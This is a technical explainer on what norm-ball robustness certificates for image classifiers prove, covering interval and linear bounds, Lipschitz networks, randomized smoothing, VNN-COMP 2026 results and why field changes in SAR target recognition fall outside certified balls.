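# What norm-ball robustness certificates mean against camouflage, weather and physical adversarial patches

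## What a norm-ball certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in a stated set. Researchers developed such proofs in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's output. For an image classifier, the stated set is usually a norm ball, which contains all images within a small numerical distance of a given image.

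These proofs could be applied to target-recognition networks, which are neural networks that find or label military objects in camera, infrared or radar images. Conditions in the field include fog, foliage, new viewing angles, painted camouflage, printed patches and decoys, and most of these alter an image by far more than the distances a typical certificate covers.

Certificates exist because testing against known attacks turned out to be a poor guide to robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified networks, describes a decade in which researchers repeatedly proposed defences that withstood the known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weakened them. Adversarial training, which trains networks on deliberately altered images, makes them harder to fool but doesn't prove that they are robust, because the search for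 the worst alteration during training is only approximate. A certificate covers every alteration in its set, including those no attacker has thought of.

### Images, scores and distances

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels on a side has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). An ordinary 8-bit camera records 256 levels, so the smallest step it can record is 1/255. The classifier computes one score per class, and its label is the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

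There are several ways to measure how far an altered image x′ is from the original x. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single number. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is how many numbers changed, regardless of the amount. L0 is not strictly a norm, but it is usually grouped with the others.

The choice of norm determines which changes a small ball contains. If every number in the 3,072-number image rises by 0.03, a faint overall brightening, the L∞ distance is 0.03, the L2 distance is about 1.66 and the L0 distance is 3,072. If instead a single pixel goes from black to white, the L2 distance is about 1.73, almost the same as before, but the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L0 distance is 3. A small L∞ ball therefore contains the brightened image but excludes the one with the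 white pixel, and a small L0 ball does the reverse.

### The formal statement

Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to image x. A norm-ball certificate for x at radius ε is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where the subscript p stands for the chosen distance. The images x′ that satisfy the condition form the perturbation set, the exact set of altered images that the certificate covers. The proof says nothing about an image outside it, even one that lies just outside.

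A norm-ball certificate applies to a single image, not to the network as a whole, so each new frame from a camera needs its own. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a lorry as a tank, a certificate for that image proves that the network will label every image in the ball as a tank.

To account for correctness, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the stated radius. This is a lower bound on the share that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball, because some images may be safe without a proof. Measuring it requires known labels. A deployed system can compute a certificate for a new image, but it cannot check whether the predicted label is correct.

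### Interval bounds on a two-number image

A norm ball contains far too many images to try one by one. The simplest way round this is to push ranges through the network in place of single numbers. A network with two inputs and two classes is small enough to do by hand. Let its margin, the score of class A minus the score of class B, be

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) - 0.2.$$

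ReLU, the most common building block of image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The label is A as long as the margin m is above zero. For the image (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the label is A.

In the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0 and 0.4, and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Neither range goes below zero, so ReLU leaves both values unchanged, and m is at least 0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Because this lower bound is positive, it certifies the label for every image in the ball.

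The true minimum of m over the same ball is 0.3, so the bound is correct but loose. The first term is smallest when x₂ is 0.5 and the second when x₂ is 0.3, so no single image produces both minima, but the interval method adds them anyway. At radius 0.15, this looseness makes certification fail. The difference ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, which ReLU turns into 0 to 0.5, and the second term is at least 0.2. The lower bound is therefore 0 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, but a certificate requires a positive bound.

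| Radius ε | Interval lower bound on m | True minimum of m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | −0.2 | 0 |

At radii between 0.15 and 0.25, every image in the ball keeps the same label, but the interval method fails to prove it. "Not certified" means that one method found no proof, while "not robust" means that the ball contains an altered image with a different label. The toy network stops being robust just past 0.25. At radius 0.26, the ball contains the image (0.34, 0.34), which is a counterexample because its margin is −0.02.

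A verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute such properties, is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Interval arithmetic is sound because each step can make the ranges too wide but never too narrow. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is not complete, as the middle rows of the table show. Soundness is what matters for safety, because an unsound verifier can approve a network that lacks the property, while a sound but incomplete one only fails to approve some networks that have it.

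Robustness and provability are also distinct properties of whole networks, and Brau and colleagues give examples of networks that may have one without the other. A network trained on heavily varied images may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A simple linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its margins may be so thin that its certificates cover only very small perturbations.

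### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

The interval method loses because it forgets that both terms share the same x₂. Linear bounds keep track of this. In place of a range for each ReLU, the verifier uses a straight line that lies below it. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz, whatever the value of z. (Where a later layer subtracts a ReLU's output, the verifier needs a line above it as well.)

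At radius 0.15 the second term of the toy network is always positive, so it needs no approximation. Replacing the first with its line gives

$$m \ge \alpha(x_1 - x_2) + x_1 + x_2 - 0.7.$$

With α = 0, the smallest value over the ball is 0, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, the x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁ − 0.7, which is at least 0.2. This is the exact minimum, and it certifies the label. A real network has thousands of ReLUs, each with a slope to choose, and the verifier tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training tunes weights.

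Even the best lines often leave the bound below zero. The verifier then picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately, a strategy known as branch-and-bound. In the toy network, one case is x₁ ≥ x₂, where the margin m is 2x₁ − 0.7, which is at least 0.2. In the other case, x₁ < x₂, m is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7. Minimising that over the whole ball gives 0 again, but only at the point (0.45, 0.25), which violates x₁ < x₂. So the verifier adds the condition to the bound as a term β(x₁ − x₂), with β zero or more. This term is never positive when x₁ < x₂, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on m. With β = 1 the expression becomes 2x₁ − 0.7, which is again at least 0.2.

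α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2026, is named after these two sets of adjustable numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools all use this method, computing linear bounds on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search.

If k ReLUs are undecided, the search may have to cover up to 2^k cases, although good bounds usually eliminate most of them early. Brau and colleagues credit Katz and others with showing that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every instance would therefore give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known fast method. The stronger claim that exact verification must take exponential time has lost its usual support, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held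 that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. These results don't make verification faster for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

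### Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

A verifier takes a finished network and tries to prove that it is robust. The alternative is to design the network so that the proof takes little extra computation. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the margin between two classes has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm and equals m at a given input, the label cannot change within an L2 distance of m/L, because the margin cannot reach zero within that distance.

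The toy network shows how this works. Its first layer stretches distances by √2, ReLU never stretches them, and adding the two terms stretches by at most √2 again. Multiplying the three gives L = 2, and the certified L2 radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The nearest image with a margin of zero is (0.35, 0.35), at a distance of about 0.255, so the certificate is nearly the best possible. For more than two classes the formula, with L now the constant for the whole list of scores, is

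$$R = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{L\sqrt{2}},$$

where F_y is the winning score. The √2 covers the possibility that the winner falls while the runner-up rises.

The toy example gives an unusually good result because its first layer is a scaled orthogonal matrix, which stretches all directions equally. For such layers, the product of the individual constants is close to the network's true constant. In an ordinary trained network the product is far too large, and the certificates shrink to almost nothing. A large margin does not help when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues show a standard 56-layer network whose margin on one image drops from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with L fixed at 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 on the same image. The design problem is therefore to keep every layer orthogonal, or nearly so, throughout training and still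 get an accurate classifier.

For years such networks stayed small and did badly on large sets of photographs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, its largest network has 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, against 14.2% for the earlier network it is compared with. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, its best network has 92.7% standard accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The training data for that network included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

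These L2 radii are not comparable with the 8/255 that is common for L∞ certificates, so a certified accuracy means little without its norm and radius. If all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, an L2 radius of 36/255 allows each to move by about 0.65/255, less than one 8-bit intensity level. The corners of an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 are at an L2 distance of about 443/255 from its center.

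The guarantee is deterministic and takes a single run of the network. Its weakness is that the theorem concerns real numbers, while computers use rounded ones. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one such certifier. In one demonstration, a network had certificates on 98.42% of the images in a test set of handwritten digits, but an even larger share had adversarial examples inside the certified radius. A common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. LipNeXt trains in reduced precision to save time, and Brau and colleagues think this makes the validity of its constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

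### Randomized smoothing

Some networks are too large or too irregular for either approach. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a sealed box. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the majority label. If p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, the majority label cannot change within an L2 radius of

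$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a vote of p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives 1.16. At p = 0.5 the radius is zero.

The reason is close to the Lipschitz argument. Averaging over noise blurs the network's decisions, so they cannot change abruptly. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of L2 distance, however erratic the underlying network is. The vote stays above one half as long as Φ⁻¹(p) is above zero, and lowering it to zero requires moving the input by at least σΦ⁻¹(p). Brau and colleagues give a slightly more general form with separate probabilities for the top two labels, which reduces to this one when the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.

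The certificate covers the majority vote over the noisy copies, not the original network run once on the clean image, so a system that relies on the certificate has to use the vote as well. More noise widens the radius for a given p but makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

The procedure estimates p from a finite number of copies and uses a statistical lower bound, so there is a small chance that a certificate is false. Hu and colleagues say this chance is usually below 0.1%, and argue that even this makes the method unsuitable where security is critical. They also note that the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, which has kept most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer.

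The second complaint, about the computation required, is more serious, especially for a system that has to label a moving vehicle from a video feed. The chance of failure matters less, because when the vote is near-unanimous, making that chance far smaller reduces the certified radius only slightly. If all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the radius is about 3.2σ at a failure rate of one in a thousand and still about 3.0σ at one in a million. Deterministic certificates are also open to some doubt in practice, because of the rounding errors described above. The number of copies also limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and a failure rate of one in a thousand, no image can have a certified radius much above 3.2σ, however robust the vote is.

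### How far the proofs reach in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 is the most recent common test of verifiers. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, award 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer. Most of the image benchmarks use L∞ balls, though some cover camera motion, generated image changes and object detectors. α,β-CROWN came first, closely followed by Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

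The most informative results come from a benchmark Konstantin Kaulen built for the competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks already trained to make proofs easy (certified training), using 10,000 test images for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet, in the last two rows, has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at time limit |
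|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training a network for certification lowers its ordinary accuracy. The CNN-7 trained for a radius of 8/255 labels only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.54% for the one trained for 2/255. Of the 8/255 network's 57.19 percentage points, 35.49 have a certificate and at most 1.34 are undecided. For the rest, roughly a fifth of all test images, the network labels the original correctly but mislabels some image within eight camera levels of it. Better verifiers would not remove this weakness, because it lies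 in the network itself.

At 2/255, it is unknown which network is more robust. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, 60.28% against 66.04%, but also more than twice as many undecided images. If every undecided image turned out to be safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrow one 72.6%. In Kaulen's view, complete verification is becoming a bottleneck, since better training is of little use if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time. For the competition, he drew 60 cases from these networks, weighted towards the slow ones, and the best tool solved 38 of them.

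Whether a verifier succeeds depends on more than the size of the network. On VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input numbers. No tool proved any property on a set of traffic-sign networks with fewer than two million parameters each. These networks restrict most of their weights to plus or minus one to save energy. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases, so no proof was possible for those.

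Transformers, the architecture behind most large current models, remain hard to certify. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark uses two networks, with two and three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and standard accuracies of 59.78% and 62.21% on CIFAR-10. The L∞ radius is 1/255. The benchmark excludes images that a basic linear-bound method could already certify and images on which a strong attack succeeded. Of the remaining 200 cases, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck proved 111, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit do not yet solve the problem, because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

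A third tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. Nobody has refuted any of them, but the benchmark is badly suited to catching errors because its designers removed nearly every case where a counterexample could be found. They warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT came tenth overall, solved 49 of 200 cases on the CIFAR-100 benchmark where α,β-CROWN solved 160, and received ten penalties elsewhere. Until someone checks ACT's transformer proofs independently, 123 is the safer figure for what verifiers can prove.

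The competition has a benchmark for catching such errors, SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples hidden where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. ACT did not enter it. Of the tools that did, NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties in 60 cases, α,β-CROWN one and Vibecheck none. As a remedy, the organisers have a longer-term goal of requiring each verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

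## Why changes in the field fall outside the ball

A certified network invites a simple argument about how it will perform in the field:

1. The network labels a large set of test images correctly and has certificates for them at radius ε.
2. Every image from the field lies within ε of one of those test images.
3. The network's answers in the field are therefore proved correct.

The first premise can be met for part of a test set. The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that two images within ε of each other always show the same thing. This is usually true at a radius of 8/255 but stops being true as ε grows. The second premise fails for almost any image from the field.

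### How far ordinary changes move an image

Suppose the L∞ radius ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the edge of a vehicle separates dark hull pixels of value 0.2 from lighter ground pixels of value 0.7. If the camera moves so that the edge falls one pixel to the side, the pixels along it change by 0.5, which is sixteen times ε. A change that large in one pixel is enough to put the whole image outside the ball. If pixel values blend linearly as an edge crosses them, the image stays inside the ball only if the edge shifts by no more than about one-sixteenth of a pixel.

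Reducing exposure is a gentler change, but a 20% drop still multiplies every value by 0.8. A pixel of 0.6 falls to 0.48, and that change of 0.12 is nearly four times ε. Only pixels darker than about 0.16 stay within the limit. If even one pixel in the image is fully white, the ball contains no uniform drop in exposure larger than 3.1%.

L2 balls have the same problem. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 numbers. A patch on 2% of it, roughly 32 by 32 pixels, covers about 3,010 of them. If each changes by 0.5, the change has an L2 length of 0.5 × √3,010, or about 27. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) reports that the radii randomized smoothing certifies for ImageNet photographs averaged 0.30, 0.61 and 1.04 at noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Within a radius of 1.04, one pixel can change by 0.5 in all three colours, but two pixels cannot.

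| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full-height edge of contrast 0.5 moves by one pixel | 0.5 | 13 |
| Exposure drops by 20%, all values 0.6 | 0.12 | 47 |
| Patch on 2% of the image changes each value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 27 |
| Radii of typical certificates | 0.031 | 0.3 to 1.0 |

Adding more noise would not make the certified radius large enough. Ghiasi and colleagues give a ceiling of about 4σ for smoothing radii, so even at that ceiling, a radius of 27 would need a σ of about 7. That is seven times the range from dark to full brightness, so the network would be labelling almost pure noise.

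Certifying more test images would make the second premise true only if every field image then had a certified neighbour. For the edge above, the centres of the balls would have to be an eighth of a pixel apart. Covering shifts of up to ten pixels in two directions and exposures from half to full would take at least 80 × 80 × 8 = 51,200 images for a single vehicle in one pose against one background. Any change in the ground texture of more than eight camera levels would require a new set.

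### Standard and extended operating conditions

Radar researchers have long distinguished standard operating conditions, where the training and test images come from similar circumstances, from extended operating conditions, where the circumstances differ in some stated way. Their images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture of the ground. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorts extended operating conditions by whether the change comes from the sensor, the target or the environment. A sensor may look down more steeply, a tank may have its turret turned or carry different equipment, and trees may hide part of it. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even fairly small changes in viewing angle can alter which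 parts of a target dominate the radar return.

The field's main benchmark, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and shows ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. In the standard test, networks train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the angle at which the radar looks down), then label 3,203 images taken at 15°. Deep networks now label about 99% of them correctly.

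MSTAR also supports limited extended tests. The T-72 and the BMP-2 each come in three variants that differ slightly in equipment such as side skirts, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026). *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses only three or four vehicle types in its tests at steeper angles. A survey of published methods, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), gives an average accuracy of 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°. To test obscuration, researchers usually erase 10% to 50% of the target from the image.

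Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *ATRNet-STAR* that real obscuration looks different. A building's radar shadow weakens the return from a vehicle, and nearby trees add their own returns. They built a larger benchmark from drone flights over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and tested ten networks on it. The table shows the best accuracy among the ten networks in each test. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

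| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% |
| Different radar band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: 15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test | 43.1% |
| Scene: open ground in training, city, factory and woodland in the test | 33.6% |
| Azimuth: a 60° sector in training, all other directions in the test | 29.0% |

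The networks performed fairly well when the radar signal changed but badly when the view or surroundings changed. These figures may overstate their performance, because some vehicles were so heavily obscured that the team could not label them.

No adversary took part in these tests, and the networks had no certificates. But certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images, so none of the ten networks could have had a certified accuracy above 33.6% in the new scenes, at any radius.

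The collapse happens partly because networks learn the surroundings along with the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a modern network on MSTAR images with the central 96 by 96 pixels blanked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 99.1% for whole images. On the newer benchmark, the network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new scenes. A version that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the wider background was lowering accuracy there.

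A norm-ball certificate would not reveal that a network relies on the grass around a vehicle to classify it. The ball limits how far each pixel value may change, without distinguishing the vehicle from the grass. A network that relies on the grass can keep the same label throughout the ball because the grass barely changes there.

Shaya also tested training sets with gaps. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had images only from an angle 45° away. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, and the network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other thirty types. When none of the vehicles had training images at the test angle, accuracy was higher, at 22.4%. The network apparently learned to associate the test angle with the thirty types it had seen there. A user would see good results for those thirty (68.6%) and get no warning about the other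 ten, even with certificates.

### Why a larger ball does not help

Enlarging the ball to include field changes makes the proofs harder. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a ball large enough to contain a change of viewpoint gives bounds too loose to prove anything useful. A better verifier would not solve the problem, because a ball that large also contains pictures of other things.

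An L∞ ball needs a radius of 0.5 to cover the one-pixel shift of the vehicle's edge. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every ball of that radius contains the uniform grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. If a network had certificates at this radius for a picture of a tank and a picture of a lorry, it would have to label the grey image as both. All the images a network certifies at radius 0.5 must therefore have the same label.

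An L2 ball large enough to contain a patch can also contain images with the target removed, because targets are often small in the frame. Suppose a vehicle covers 1% of a 224-by-224 colour image, or about 1,505 values, and differs from the ground by 0.3 in each value. Painting it out changes the image by an L2 distance of 0.3 × √1,505, or about 12. A ball of radius 27, large enough for the patch, therefore also contains the same scene without the vehicle. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give ImageNet examples in which they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at a distance of 22.

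A network is excessively invariant if its predicted label stays the same when the true label changes. In the usual adversarial example, the predicted label changes although the object does not. A certificate rules out the usual adversarial examples within its ball. But if the ball is large enough to include inputs with a different true label, the certificate guarantees that the network is excessively invariant on them.

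Tramèr and colleagues showed that changes inside the ball can alter which digit people see in an image. They examined a network for handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. They altered 100 test digits automatically, moving each towards the most similar digit of another class without leaving the ball, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. For 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

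The network kept the original label for 96% of the automated images, in line with its certificates. Its labels matched the people's on only 63% of those images and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof behind the 87% figure was sound, but it defined a correct answer as one that matched the original digit's label, even if the altered image now showed a different digit.

On the automatically generated images whose labels had changed, an undefended network agreed with the people 51% of the time, while five networks built for robustness agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Training with small rotations and shifts reduced the problem but did not remove it.

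A radius of 0.4 is very large for photographs, so the experiment does not show that certified balls of radius 8/255 contain many images with the wrong label. But problems can appear at radii much smaller than 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255, twice the usual radius, made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. They also found that training for L∞ radii below 0.1 already made digit networks more invariant than undefended ones.

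We are also unlikely to find a better distance to replace the L-p norms. Under an ideal measure, images of the same thing would always be closer together than images of different things. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing one is as hard as solving the recognition task.

### Valid certificates on wrong labels

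A system could also compute a certificate for each frame as it arrives. Each field image is then the centre of its own ball and no longer has to lie near a certified test image, but the label the system gives it may still be wrong.

Ghiasi and colleagues showed that an adversary can exploit this. They altered photographs in ways that a person would hardly notice but that are large in the L2 or L∞ norm. The network mislabelled the altered images, and the certifier still issued certificates for them. They call these certificates spoofed, although they are mathematically valid. The network does give the same label to every image in the ball around the altered one, but that label is wrong.

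On CIFAR-10 networks with certificates at an L∞ radius of 8/255, about 33% of the altered images received a certificate for a wrong label, while only 28% to 29% of the unaltered images received one for the right label. With randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii on average than the unaltered ones at every noise level, such as 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet this was true only at the lowest noise level, and barely. At σ = 1, the altered images' radii averaged 0.64, against 1.04 for the unaltered images. A system could therefore reject images with small radii, but it would also reject many unaltered images because their radii vary so widely.

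In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (AAAI 2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues reported that much smaller changes can make a network certify a wrong label. In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. After a change of L2 length 4, the network mislabelled the image with a certified radius of 1.23. The earlier attack needed a change of length 13.28 to get a radius of 1.14 on the same image. The two certificates do not contradict each other, because the centres of the balls are 4 apart and their radii add up to only 1.63, so the balls do not overlap.

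Both attacks assume full knowledge of the network and alter image files directly, so they don't show that paint or a printed pattern on a real vehicle could achieve the same. They do show that a large certified radius is poor evidence that a label is correct. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the more general point that certificates alone cannot distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, because adversarial images can have certificates too. This is a danger in a weapon system, where an operator might assume that a certified label is correct.

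### The case for certifying norm balls

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the fullest defence of this work in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They argue that certification is worth pursuing, but accept that its practical impact so far is unclear. They also accept that critics find the norm-ball model too weak, because real adversaries don't keep to small changes, and too strong, because it assumes an adversary who can set every pixel at will.

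The most persuasive argument for norm-ball certification is that robustness to such small changes is a minimum requirement. If an invisible change can make a network classify a tank as a lorry, there is little reason to trust it with a visible one. A failed certification attempt is therefore informative when the verifier finds a counterexample, since that exposes a real defect, but a successful attempt shows much less. Training a network to be certifiable also lowers its ordinary accuracy. A buyer might reasonably prefer a more accurate network that fails the test, particularly if no adversary can reach the data between the sensor and the network.

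Mangal and colleagues also describe L-p robustness as the bedrock for other kinds. Rotating an image by up to 10° moves its pixels far outside any useful ball, but the angle is a single number in a small range, so geometric verification applies much of the same method to the angle. This is a good reason to develop the methods, but a certificate for a pixel ball still does not cover a rotation. Mangal and colleagues also cite experiments in which training for L-p robustness improved robustness to other changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite others in which it reduced robustness to other small changes, so the benefit has to be measured for each network and each kind of change.

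Verification can improve on norm balls by covering one modelled change at a time, such as a range of camera angles or fog densities, as long as the model of that change is accurate. This doesn't require a general definition of when two images mean the same thing. The lack of such a definition is a further argument for norm balls, and an ideal distance is indeed difficult to construct. A second network could judge similarity, but an adversary might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless.

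Mangal and colleagues also list side benefits of robustness, including better transfer to new tasks and decisions that are easier to interpret. They regard robustness as necessary for what they call conceptual soundness, which means that a network's decisions rest on grounds a person would accept. Their example of an unsound network is one that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Robustness may be necessary for soundness, but it is not sufficient, because a network that recognises vehicles by the surrounding ground could still be stable to small changes. Blanking out the vehicle, as Shaya did, is a more direct test and takes only a couple of extra training runs.

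The central claim of the defence is that certificates end the contest between attackers and defenders. Mangal and colleagues support it with a theorem. Let D be the distribution of unaltered images, and let D′ be any distribution that an adversary can produce by moving each image at most ε. Then

$$\text{certified accuracy on } D \;\le\; \text{accuracy on } D'.$$

The theorem assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label does not change within ε of any image. Both assumptions are plausible for small ε, and the result is useful because it turns certificates for individual images into a statement about a whole population. It is also a rigorous version of the three-step argument about field performance, with the false premise stated as an explicit condition that the images come from D before the adversary alters them. A new scene, viewing angle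 or vehicle variant replaces D with a different distribution, which the theorem does not cover.

A second theorem concerns systems that compute a certificate for each incoming image and give no label when certification fails. It states that an image with a certificate is not an adversarial example. The proof also assumes an adversary who stays within ε, but adversaries who spoof certificates exceed that limit. An adversary can also exploit the system's option of giving no label. When Vo and colleagues tried to force a particular wrong label at σ = 0.5 with changes of L2 length 2, the smoothed network gave no label in 84% of cases. That may be enough for an adversary who only wants a vehicle to go unrecognised. If the system refers such images to a person, the adversary can still add to that person's workload.

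Adversaries can also exploit the software that issues the certificates. Leino (one of Mangal's co-authors) and others developed the certifier with the flaws mentioned earlier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes one flaw that let an adversary who chose a network's initial weights obtain certificates for images that were not robust, even after someone had trained the network for robustness. The same paper rules out all the flaws with a new certifier that has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, but such a proof cannot repair the mismatch with field conditions.

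Mangal and colleagues argue, against the common view, that robustness need not reduce accuracy. If images with different labels are at least 2ε apart, there is always a function that labels every image correctly, is robust at radius ε and is easy to certify from its Lipschitz constant. They acknowledge that training may not find this function. On ImageNet, LipNeXt is still far from that ideal at an L2 radius of 36/255. Even if training did find the ideal function for that radius, its certificates would cover only changes of L2 length up to 0.14, about a two-hundredth of the length of the patch.

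## Viewing angle and distance: geometric verification

Geometric verification replaces the norm ball with a range of values for a few numbers, such as a rotation angle, a scale factor or the distance a camera moves. It aims to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every value in the range, however much the pixels change.

Write κ for the parameter, or list of parameters, and g_x(κ) for the image that the transformation produces from image x. If B is the range of allowed values, a certificate is a proof that

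$$f(g_x(\kappa)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } \kappa \in B.$$

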